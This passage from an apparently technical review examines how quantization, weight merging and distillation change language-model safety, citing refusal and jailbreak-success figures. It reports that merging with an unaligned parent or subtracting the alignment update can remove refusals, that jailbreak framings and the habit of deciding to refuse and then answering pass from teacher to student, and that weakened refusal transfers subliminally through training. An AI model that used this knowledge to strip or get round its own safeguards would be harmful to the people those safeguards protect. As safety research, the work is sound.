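A developer with little memory to spare can quantize a larger model or choose one that was small from the start. At 4 bits, the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model take about 0.75 GB, less than the 1 GB that a 0.5-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. Lin and colleagues compared these options (in percent):

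| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.5 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 61.9 | 29.0 | 56.9 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| MobiLlama-500M | 55.8 | 32.3 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 45.5 |

They conclude that quantized models do better in every dimension, but SmolLM2 beats the quantized Qwen on privacy by 8 points. The fairness scores are also weak evidence. Unquantized Qwen2.5 models score 72% with 1.5 billion parameters but only 30% with 3 billion and 28% with 7 billion, so choosing the 1.5-billion-parameter model makes quantization look better.

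The main result holds without that column. On the other three measures, the quantized Qwen averages 62%, compared with 53% for SmolLM2 and 52% for the small Qwen. At least for ethics and robustness, quantizing a somewhat larger model seems to be the better use of limited memory. Lin and colleagues did not test truthfulness or refusal, so a developer who cares about those would need to compare the models directly.

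## What merging does to safety behavior

Quantization and pruning alter only the weights a model already has, while merging adds weight changes from another model, which may never have learned to refuse or may have lost its refusals during fine-tuning. Under the merging formula, averaging a chat model equally with a mathematics model keeps only half of the weight change that taught the chat model to refuse.

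The refusal margin m from the discussion of quantization, which is positive when a model refuses, shows what that could do. Suppose the shared ancestor has a margin of -1 on every harmful request. Alignment training adds 5 for a blatant request and 1.5 for a borderline one, and mathematics training adds nothing:

| Request | Chat model | Mathematics model | Merged checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | -1 + 5 = 4 | -1 | -1 + 2.5 = 1.5 |
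| Borderline | -1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | -1 | -1 + 0.75 = -0.25 |

The merged checkpoint still refuses the blatant request but answers the borderline one. If the mathematics training had also made the model more likely to answer any request, say by lowering the margin by 4, the merged checkpoint would answer both. This illustration assumes that the margin changes in proportion to the weights, which is often not true of real networks.

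### Why refusal rates don't average

Most merging experiments use some of these methods:

| Method | How it combines the parents |
|---|---|
| Linear averaging | Takes a weighted average of the weights |
| Task arithmetic | Adds each parent's change times a chosen factor, and the factors need not add up to 1 |
| SLERP | Moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line |
| TIES | Drops small changes, takes a vote on the direction of the rest and averages those that agree |
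| DARE | Drops some changes at random before merging, often in combination with TIES |

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested four of them on two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. They had trained one version to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, from 0 to 3. All the merges gave both parents equal weight (in percent):

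| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either training | 28.7 | 92.9 | 0.3 |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained to grade | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear averaging | 81.1 | 81.0 | 12.7 |
| SLERP | 81.2 | 80.5 | 12.9 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.6 |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3 | 72.9 | 0.8 |

The average of the parents' refusal rates is 44%, but every merged model refused more than 80% of jailbreaks. The ability to grade harm almost disappeared. (The grading model's own refusal rate of 0.8% probably doesn't mean that it helped attackers, since it had learned to reply with a grade.)

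Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the two updates. The refusal training used about 262,000 examples and the grading training about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update, so half of the refusal update is still at least twice the size of the whole grading update.

When the refusal training was repeated with only 9,000 examples, the parent refused 77.0% of jailbreaks and the linear average refused 58.8%. DARE with TIES, which had preserved refusal best, now preserved it worst, at 29.2%. Equal merging weights therefore don't give equal influence, and a method that protects refusal in one pair of models can fail in another.

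### Merging with an unsafe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) describe the finding more strongly in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, writing that misalignment "transfers trivially".

A merged model can be less safe than both of its parents. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model with a mathematics model of the same family. The parents complied with 54.8% and 46.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, and a TIES merge of the two complied with 62.0%.

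As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues proposed using safety data when choosing the merging coefficients. Suppose a coefficient of 0.7 for the mathematics model gives 70% accuracy and a 60% refusal rate, while 0.5 gives 66% and 90%. A search that maximizes only accuracy selects 0.7, while one that maximizes the sum of the two scores selects 0.5. This requires little beyond some extra testing, but it can't help if no coefficient gives acceptable results on both measures.

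### Blending an aligned model back toward its base

Some developers merge an aligned model with its base model, the pretrained model it came from. Alignment training tends to make models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that blending in some of the base model's weights partly corrects this.

After alignment, Gemma-3-12B's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 53 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. A blend with 90% of the aligned model reduced this gap to 43 points. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 41.4%, and the instruction-following score fell by only one point. On these measures, the blend looks clearly better than the aligned model.

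The safety results look very different. Hu and colleagues used ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark on which higher scores are better, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge and on which lower scores are better:

| Share of aligned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
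| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the aligned model erased about two thirds of Gemma's improvement on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's. Hazardous knowledge changed little, which is unsurprising because teaching a model to refuse doesn't necessarily remove that knowledge.

Gemma's ToxiGen score is 43.2% or 43.3% at every step from the base model to the 50% blend. The amount of toxic text a model writes is unlikely to stay that constant, so the score may instead reflect models that give nearly every test item the same answer. ToxiGen also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The sweep shows that some learned safety behavior can vanish after a small change in the blend, but not whether refusal vanishes too.

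### Is a merge at least as safe as its base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that blending the base and aligned models adds no new risk. Anyone can already download the base model, which they call a "safety floor", and they describe the blend as "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

The averaging formula doesn't guarantee that a merged model will score within the range of its parents. All of the Qwen blends scored slightly below their base model on ToxiGen (57.8% to 59.3%, against 60.3%), and all of the Gemma blends scored slightly above their base model on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but Mistral's TIES merge scored well outside its parents' range.

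Comparing safety scores alone also leaves out capability. The 90% Gemma blend followed instructions 76.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the base model, and solved 55.1% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 16.3%. If such a blend also lost its refusals, it would be much more useful to an attacker than the base model. A better version of the argument would be that a blend gives attackers little they couldn't make themselves, because people can already remove refusal from an open aligned model. According to Song and Zheng, subtracting the weight change that alignment produced is enough to do this.

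That version is plausible, but it concerns the risk that publishing a merge adds to the world. A company that wants to serve the merge to its customers needs to know whether it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the aligned model it would replace, so showing that it is no worse than a model without any alignment training is not enough. Hu and colleagues themselves advise rigorous safety testing before anyone deploys a merged model.

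### Merging as a repair after fine-tuning

Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, and Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, repaired this by averaging the fine-tuned model with its aligned starting point:

θ = (1 - λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned

The method needs no safety data and no further training. They chose λ by performance on the new task, and values around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The attack success rates are for HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and the aligned starting point complied with 1.2% of them:

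| Fine-tuned for | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, merged | Task score, aligned | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Using software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The merged models kept all of the improvement on the new tasks and recovered much of the lost refusal behavior. For medical advice, Farn and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 4.1% in the merged model, far below the two parents' average of about 20%. As in the margin example, fine-tuning may have pushed many requests only slightly past the point where the model stops refusing, so undoing about half of the push brings most of them back. In the blends that Hu and colleagues made, merging instead shrank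 the update that had aligned the model.

Attack success depended on the merging method. SLERP and DARE left the medical model with attack success rates of 24.3% and 23.4%. The gap between SLERP and linear averaging is surprisingly large, because Choudhary and colleagues found that the two methods are nearly the same when the models are close together. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, which may explain part of the gap, but they also report that attack success rose more slowly with λ under linear averaging.

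The experiments covered only fine-tuning on harmless data, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They didn't measure over-refusal, though the stable task scores make it unlikely that the merged models refused everything.

Other methods extend the idea to models without an aligned starting point, or merge more selectively. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) merges medical and financial models with general chat models that have learned to refuse. It reports that the merged models were about as safe as the chat models and lost little specialist skill. SafeMERGE, a 2025 method that Song and Zheng describe, merges only selected layers.

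A model repaired by merging can still have faults that average scores don't show. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which covers 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, found that merging can cause stretches of degenerate text even when overall performance seems to improve. A developer who repairs a model this way should read some of its longer replies.

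### Keeping safety and task updates apart

Averaging treats all weights alike. LED-Merging instead tries to find the weights that matter for safety and those that matter for another skill, and to keep the two from interfering. It has four steps:

1. For each skill, score every weight in the fine-tuned model and in the base model by |w × ∂ℓ/∂w|, the same measure that Q-resafe uses.
2. Keep only the weights that score highly in both models.
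3. Remove any weight that more than one skill has selected.
4. Add each skill's changes to the base model, but only at the weights that remain for that skill.

Suppose weights 1, 2 and 3 are selected for safety, and weights 3 and 4 for mathematics. The merged model includes the safety changes to weights 1 and 2 and the mathematics change to weight 4. Weight 3 is selected for both, so it keeps its value from the base model.

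Ma and colleagues measured harmful compliance on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The results for the Mistral models were (in percent):

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8 | 53.1 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics model | 46.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8 | 69.6 | 60.9 |
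| TIES | 62.0 | 79.8 | 59.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 24.2 | 50.3 |
| LED-Merging without step 3 | 63.0 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The method made the merged model much safer than either parent, but the model lost most of the mathematical skill that was the reason for merging. On GSM8K, it did no better than the chat model. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 14.2%, compared with 9.7% for the chat model and 27.3% for the mathematics model. Step 3 accounts for both effects, since leaving it out restored the mathematical skill and removed the safety.

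The Llama 3 models show the same problem. Both parents solved about 80% of the GSM8K problems, but the merged model solved 50%. Merging the Llama chat model with a programming model went better. The merged model complied with 14.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 21.5% for the chat model. It scored 47.2% on a programming test, compared with 33.6% for the programming model. But Model Stock, an existing averaging method, did almost as well on the same pair, with 17.3% compliance and a programming score of 47.0%.

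Ma and colleagues note that a model can look safe because merging has destroyed its ability to follow instructions, and they exclude several failed merges for this reason. However, their comparison does not include over-refusal rates, so some of LED-Merging's advantage could come from refusing too much.

*MAPES* (2026) selects weights differently, starting from models that each specialize in one value. For each value, it calculates which direction of change would make the base model's answers better by that value. For each weight, it then favors the model whose change best matches the direction calculated for that model's value.

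### Merging reasoning models with aligned ones

Merging can add long step-by-step reasoning to an aligned model without the expense of training for it, but the reasoning parent may be less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, and the ordinary chat version to 3.9%. The two versions also differ in their training data, so reasoning may not be the cause. But in Qwen3 models, where users can switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights, switching it on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and the increase was significant at three of the four model sizes.

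A reasoning model can also write something harmful in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore judge both parts, as tests of merged reasoning models should. To repair safety behavior, Latif and colleagues use further training instead of merging. Each update also pulls the weights slightly back toward their starting values, which limits drift much as averaging with the starting model does.

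A merged model's behavior can be hard to control by adjusting the proportions of the blend. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged reasoning and direct-answer versions of Qwen3 in different proportions and found that reasoning behavior changed abruptly instead of gradually. If refusal changes just as abruptly, a developer can learn little about the safety of one blend by testing a neighboring one.

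Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, tested the combination directly. They merged a Qwen2.5-7B chat model, which they had fine-tuned on safety data, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model (in percent):

| Model | HarmBench compliance | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 8 | 13.3 | 69.4 | 71.7 |
| Reasoning model | 46 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 52.5 |
| Linear averaging | 31 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 57.3 |
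| Task arithmetic | 40 | 6.7 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| LED-Merging | 36 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 2 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 23.1 |
| ReasonAny | 8 | 33.3 | 86.3 | 72.7 |

The models merged with linear averaging, task arithmetic and LED-Merging complied with about four to five times as many harmful requests as the safety model and lost nearly all of the reasoning model's ability on AIME. The TIES model had the lowest compliance rate only because it stopped producing usable text. LED-Merging's 36% compliance rate suggests that its good results with other models may not carry over.

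ReasonAny also separates the two updates, but chooses the reasoning weights in the opposite way. It keeps the safety model's changes at the weights with the largest gradients and the reasoning model's changes at those with the smallest, and drops any weight that appears in both groups. Yang and colleagues chose this rule after copying a tenth of the reasoning model's changes into the base model. Changes at low-gradient weights raised its GSM8K score to 83.2%, while changes at high-gradient weights broke the model. They conclude that reasoning lies in the low-gradient weights. A simpler possible explanation is that changing only some of the weights a model is most sensitive to could break it, whatever those weights do.

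ReasonAny is the best of these merges, matching the safety model on HarmBench and nearly matching the reasoning model on GSM8K. But it solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 18 for the reasoning model. The comparison does not include over-refusal rates.

### Preference training before or after the merge

Aakanksha and colleagues compared both orders directly. They fine-tuned copies of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on either general or safety data, then merged them with SLERP. Direct preference optimization came either before the merge, on each parent, or after it. GPT-4 judged the replies in six languages. The table shows the change in harmful replies relative to the starting model, and how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's replies to ordinary prompts:

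| Training | Change in harmful replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → merging | -58.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning → preference optimization → merging | -57.8% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning → merging → preference optimization | -61.2% | 74.0% |
| Preference optimization on safety data only, no merging | -68.2% | 75.0% |

Aligning the model with preference optimization after merging made it safer but less helpful than aligning it before merging. The safety difference is small. If the starting model had given harmful replies to 30% of the prompts, the rate would be 11.6% with alignment after merging and 12.7% with alignment before.

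The unmerged model in the last row did better on both measures than the one aligned after merging. It isn't necessarily the best choice, because ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal whether it refused too many harmless requests that look harmful. But its results suggest that the amount of safety data matters more here than the order of merging and alignment.

Results also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. After preference optimization, linear merging reduced harm in English by about 25 points less than training a single model on mixed data did, while TIES did 15 points better than mixed training in Russian. A developer who merges multilingual models therefore needs to test refusal in each language. Cohere, whose researchers ran this comparison, later added a polishing stage after merging in its own model, and *Command A* (2025) reports that this stage recovered scores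 that merging had lowered.

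## What distillation passes on and what it removes

A distilled student learns only from its teacher's answers or probabilities, while a merged model gets its parents' weight changes directly. The effect of distillation on safety therefore depends on whether the student is already aligned. A student without alignment training has to learn refusal from its teacher or from later training, so its safety right after distillation depends on how much refusal it inherits. A student that is already an aligned chat model can also lose existing refusals.

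### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in three aligned chat models. Each learned from a larger model in its own family: Llama 3.2 3B from an 8B teacher, Gemma 2 2B from a 9B teacher and Qwen2.5-3B from a 7B teacher. The training data was about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers. The training objective gave equal weight to predicting the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities. Training updated only small adapters.

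The experiment varied the prompt template, which is the text placed around each request. The chat template used each model's own turn markers, while the non-chat template used plain labels such as "Instruction" and "Response". All the models were then tested with the chat template, as most users would run them. The attack success rates were (in percent):

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | Non-chat template | Chat template |
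|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Distillation with the chat template made every student comply more often. The non-chat template did much less damage, except to Llama on HarmBench. That exception may not be typical, because two other versions of the imitation loss left Llama's HarmBench rate at about 12.5%.

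Much of the loss looks like the familiar damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, and the teacher is probably not the main cause. When Gemma trained on the reference answers with the chat template but no teacher, it complied with 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. Llama on HarmBench is again different, at 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that alignment training ties refusal to the chat markers. A student then trained to answer thousands of harmless requests between the same markers may lose that association. Consistent with this, the refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the chat template and at least 0.97 without it. But Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points in a run where the similarity was 0.97, so a shift in the refusal direction is no more reliable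 as a warning here than it was for quantized models.

They also argue that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results don't clearly support this. When only one model used the chat template, attack success stayed within 2.3 points of its starting value. The large increases for Gemma appeared only when both models used it. The student may have learned less when the templates didn't match, and the paper gives no general scores for those runs.

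Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling without the chat template and deploying with it. This lowers quality somewhat, since Gemma's answers overlapped less with the reference answers (a score of 23.6, compared with 30.2). It may also hide damage instead of preventing it. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the template, and when the researchers tested the models without it, the Gemma student distilled this way complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation.

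### Safe answers that made students less safe

Adding refusals to the distillation data seems like an obvious remedy, but it can backfire. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, gave about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its answers. They tested the students on MultiJail, a different set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. o1-mini itself gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of them. The students' rates were (in percent):

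| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up when the team repeated the training, but Llama's could have been due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of adapters gave a similar result (19.8%).

The best supported of the paper's three explanations is that many of the teacher's answers were "boundary" examples, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A judge model classed 33% of the answers as boundary examples and 57% as simple refusals. As the last column shows, training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and roughly halved Gemma's rate. However, a student that sees only simple refusals might also refuse harmless requests,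 and the team did not measure this.

Another explanation is that training on a narrow task makes a student forget older skills, including refusal. All three students got worse at grade-school mathematics, by 5 to 8 points. But the scores of Llama and Qwen fell about as much after training with the simple refusals, training that made them safer. Forgetting may contribute, but the mathematics scores are poor evidence that it caused the loss of safety.

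Finally, the students may have amplified the teacher's mistakes. The team did not test this by removing o1-mini's unsafe answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) offers some indirect support, based on training more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, their agreement rose most on inputs that the teacher got wrong. One reason may be that separately trained models already agree on most of the right answers. This result makes it plausible that students copy errors, but these models were far too small to refuse anything.

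Better language skills may explain part of Qwen's apparent loss of safety. Before distillation, 87% of its Swahili replies were unintelligible or irrelevant. That share fell by about 10 percentage points afterwards, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. Some of the new unsafe replies probably contained harmful content that the model previously couldn't express.

### Reading the scores of the DeepSeek-R1 models

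DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared these with ordinary chat models of the same families. On one refusal measure, the chat models averaged 55.58% and the distilled models 50.65%. The team then fine-tuned the distilled models on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and reasoning, and their average rose to 65.88%.

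The first drop looks like a loss of refusal, but the harm rate fell too, from 5.58% to 3.13%. The definitions of the scores explain how both can happen. The benchmark, which much of the same team introduced as *CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), sorts replies to risky questions into four kinds. The measure that fell counts only refusals that also offer responsible guidance. A separate measure counts all refusals, so subtraction gives the full breakdown (in percent):

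| Reply to a risky question | Chat models | Distilled from R1 | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with responsible guidance | 55.58 | 50.65 | 65.88 |
| Plain refusal | 5.07 | 8.71 | 1.04 |
| Harmless answer | 33.77 | 37.51 | 31.53 |
| Harmful answer | 5.58 | 3.13 | 1.55 |

The distilled models refused only 1.3 points less often than the chat models, so most of the 4.9-point drop came from refusals that no longer included guidance. A harmless answer isn't necessarily a failure either. One benchmark question is why people in China's western region are generally poor, which a model can answer without insulting anyone.

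The averages also hide differences between models. The harm rate fell most for the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, from 15.8% to 7.1%. But Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B gave no harmful answers as chat models, and their distilled counterparts had harm rates of 1.3% and 0.9%.

This is also not a true before-and-after comparison. The paper uses the chat models as the starting points, but DeepSeek built all except the 70-billion-parameter model from pretrained versions without that alignment training. For those five, the results compare a student of R1 with a conventionally aligned relative and don't measure how much alignment the student lost. The rise to 65.88% is better evidence because it compares the same distilled models before and after the safety training. Their scores on mathematics, science and code changed by -4.1 to +5.0 points. The paper does not report over-refusal.

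### Why copying a teacher's safe reasoning can fail

A student that copies a reasoning model learns its chain of thought as well as its answers. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, combined harmful questions with jailbreak templates and collected R1's replies. They then trained four reasoning models on 1,000 replies that a safety classifier had approved and 100 answers to harmless prompts. Attack success, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, remained high, falling from 63% to 38% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and only from 60% to 58% in Qwen3-14B.

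In R1's reasoning, the team found five risky patterns:

- The model never notices that the request is harmful.
- It considers fulfilling the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but considers going along with the framing around it, such as a role that the jailbreak asks it to play.
- It mentions harmful details while explaining why it should refuse.
- It decides to refuse, then answers anyway.

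The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of examples with hesitation over the framing doubled, from 33% to 66%. Although such a reply can be harmless in itself, it gives the student an example of treating a jailbreak's instructions as worth considering. In a test with 250 training examples, removing every pattern except this one didn't improve safety. Removing this one as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

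Filtering that strictly would have left only 6.6% of the data. Instead, the team told R1 to look for risks first, refuse immediately if it found any, and not reconsider because of a fictional framing. The students then did much better (in percent):

| Student | Attack success, before | R1's usual safe replies | R1 with better instructions | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, better instructions |
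|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.3 | 38.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 60.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 58.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 52.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

The test used only 50 harmful questions, but the improvement is large and appears in all four models. Short reasoning written by GPT-4o worked about as well as R1's long reasoning. A fixed refusal with an empty chain of thought worked badly, leaving the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate at 63.3%.

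Without the 100 harmless examples, over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model was as high as 54.7%. Both these examples and the prompts used to measure over-refusal came from XSTest, so the figures in the table may be lower than they would be on a different test.

### ThinkSafe: the student as its own teacher

Even good safety data can damage other skills if it is written in a style foreign to the student. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, avoid this by having the student write the data itself:

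1. Add an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Collect the student's reasoning and answer. For harmless prompts, collect its normal reply.
3. Discard any reply that a safety classifier rejects.
4. Train the student on the remaining replies, without the added instruction.

This works only if the student can already recognize harm but tends to comply anyway. The instruction gets the student to refuse, and the training makes refusal the default.

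Lee and colleagues justify the method with a formula for how far safety training has to move a model. Let p be the student's current distribution over replies to a prompt, and α the share of those replies that the classifier accepts. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to accepted replies. For any target distribution r that contains only accepted replies,

KL(r‖p) = -log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if the target keeps the student's relative probabilities among safe replies. If a student gives safe reply A 15% of the time, safe reply B 5% of the time and unsafe replies otherwise, α is 0.2 and the unavoidable term is 1.61. Among the student's safe replies, 75% are A and 25% are B. A teacher with the reverse proportions adds 0.55, for a total of 2.16.

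The added instruction can also change the student's preferences among safe replies, so the formula doesn't guarantee that ThinkSafe moves the model less than a teacher would. A smaller move doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. The experiments, however, mostly favor the method. The table compares it with SafeChain, which copies R1's reasoning and answers, and STAR-1, which uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger teacher (in percent):

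| Student | HarmBench compliance, before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning score, before | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 9.6 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 41.2 | 24.4 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 57.0 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 52.3 | 44.5 | 21.3 | 27.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Copying R1 made both Qwen3 models less safe. On StrongREJECT, SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 4.5% to 39.0%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 0.3%. With ThinkSafe, these four models refused at most 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

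The students of R1 gained less, which fits the assumption that a student needs some safety knowledge to draw on. STAR-1 did better than ThinkSafe on the distilled Llama model, but it refused 12.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe. A pretrained model that has never learned to refuse would probably need outside examples.

The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, selected ThinkSafe's training data and judged most of the safety tests, which weakens the comparison. The students could therefore have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular. Repeating the tests with a different judge would show how much of the advantage remains.

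### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits that never appear in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its answers to unrelated prompts. They train a student on those answers, then ask it about animals. The student may favor cats, even if the training data contained only number sequences.

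Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting point by a small change Δ, and the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. On any training text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is

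η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. For example, if J = (1, 2), Δ = (0.3, -0.1) and η = 1, the output differs by 0.1 and the step is (0.1, 0.2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product is still positive, at 0.01.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the trait's transfer depends mainly on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

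Researchers disagree about whether the shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because otherwise the two networks would connect the same patterns in the data to different traits. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. Prompts on a broad range of subjects also seem to make transfer between models easier. Together, these results suggest that a shared origin makes transfer more likely but is not required, so using a teacher from another model family is not a reliable safeguard against it.

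### How much lost refusal a student inherits

A love of cats is harmless, but a weakness in refusal might pass on in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this with teachers whose refusal they had deliberately weakened to different degrees. The teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started as the same chat model trained on the answers. Control students trained on answers from the unweakened teacher to the same prompts. The table shows compliance with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench (in percent):

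| Teacher's refusal | Llama 2 7B, teacher | Student | Qwen2.5-7B, teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Severely weakened | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Most severely weakened | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

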